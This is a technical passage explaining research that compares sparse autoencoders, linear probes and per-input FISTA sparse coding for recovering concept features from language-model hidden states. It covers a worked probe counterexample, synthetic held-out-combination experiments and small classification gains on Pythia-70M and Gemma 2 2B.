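$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \quad v_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A linear probe with weights $w = (1, 1/\sqrt3)$ then gives

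$$w^{\top} h = z_1 - z_3$$

On the training data, this probe perfectly detects whether concept 1 is stronger than 0.5. If concept 3 is absent, the probe outputs $z_1$, and if concept 1 is absent, the output is zero or negative. But for a new combination with $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.6$, the output is only 0.3, so the probe misses concept 1 even though it is strongly present. An SAE's encoder also computes one weighted sum per feature before its nonlinearity, so it can fail in the same way.

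The alternative is to solve for the code separately for every hidden state, given a dictionary $D$ whose columns are the decoder directions:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_z\; \tfrac12 \lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

In the example, the three directions sum to zero, so every exact code has the form $(0.9 + c,\; c,\; 0.6 + c)$. If activations can't be negative, $c$ must be at least zero, and the penalty is smallest at $c = 0$. So for a small $\lambda$, the solution is close to the true code $(0.9, 0, 0.6)$, even though this pair never occurred in training.

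Barin-Pacela and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm called FISTA. It starts with all activations at zero, compares the current reconstruction with $h$, adjusts the activations to reduce the error, sets small ones to zero, and repeats. The result depends only on the hidden state and the dictionary, and no encoder is involved that could have learned patterns specific to the training combinations. However, FISTA needs many steps for each hidden state instead of a single pass.

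Results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggest that linear recovery could need far more dimensions than nonlinear recovery. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden state with 4,096 dimensions lies between the two. These estimates are rough because they come from scaling formulas with the constants left out.

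The researchers used synthetic hidden states with up to 10,000 true features and held back some combinations for testing. When FISTA was given the true dictionary, a classifier using its codes detected a chosen feature in new combinations with about 97 percent accuracy at every size, so the hidden states contained the information needed. When the researchers also learned the dictionary, using FISTA to compute the codes during training, accuracy on new combinations was 92 percent with up to 500 true features, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe.

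The bigger problem, however, was the dictionary. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, recovery hardly improved, because many of the decoder directions were wrong. Solving the code for each input helps only if the dictionary is good, and no method in these experiments learned a good dictionary at a large scale. With 5,000 true features, the directions learned with FISTA had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its codes were no better than those of SAEs. More data helped at a small scale. With 100 true features in 47 dimensions, the FISTA method recovered nearly all the features from about a thousand samples, whereas SAEs still fell short with larger training sets.

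These failures seem to conflict with the toy model of Bolik and colleagues, in which SAEs handled pairs of features well. In that model, features occurred independently, so the training data included every kind of pair, and every active feature had the same strength. Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld combinations and let the strengths vary. Some of their settings are also demanding, such as 47 dimensions for 100 features of which 10 can be active, which is close to the minimum at which recovery worked in their own tests.

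On real models, the gains were small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on codes for eight text datasets and compared them with classifiers trained directly on the hidden states:

| Model | Codes from FISTA | SAE codes | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

For Gemma, the FISTA codes beat the SAE codes on all eight datasets. But the test texts resembled the training texts, and the comparison involved no edits to the model, so it tested neither new combinations nor causal composition. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. Researchers could build one from factorial prompts that vary topic, format and language. For example, they could leave all Spanish poems out of the data used to learn the dictionary, then check whether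 the codes for Spanish poems still contain the "Spanish" and "poem" features and whether changing either feature has its usual effect.
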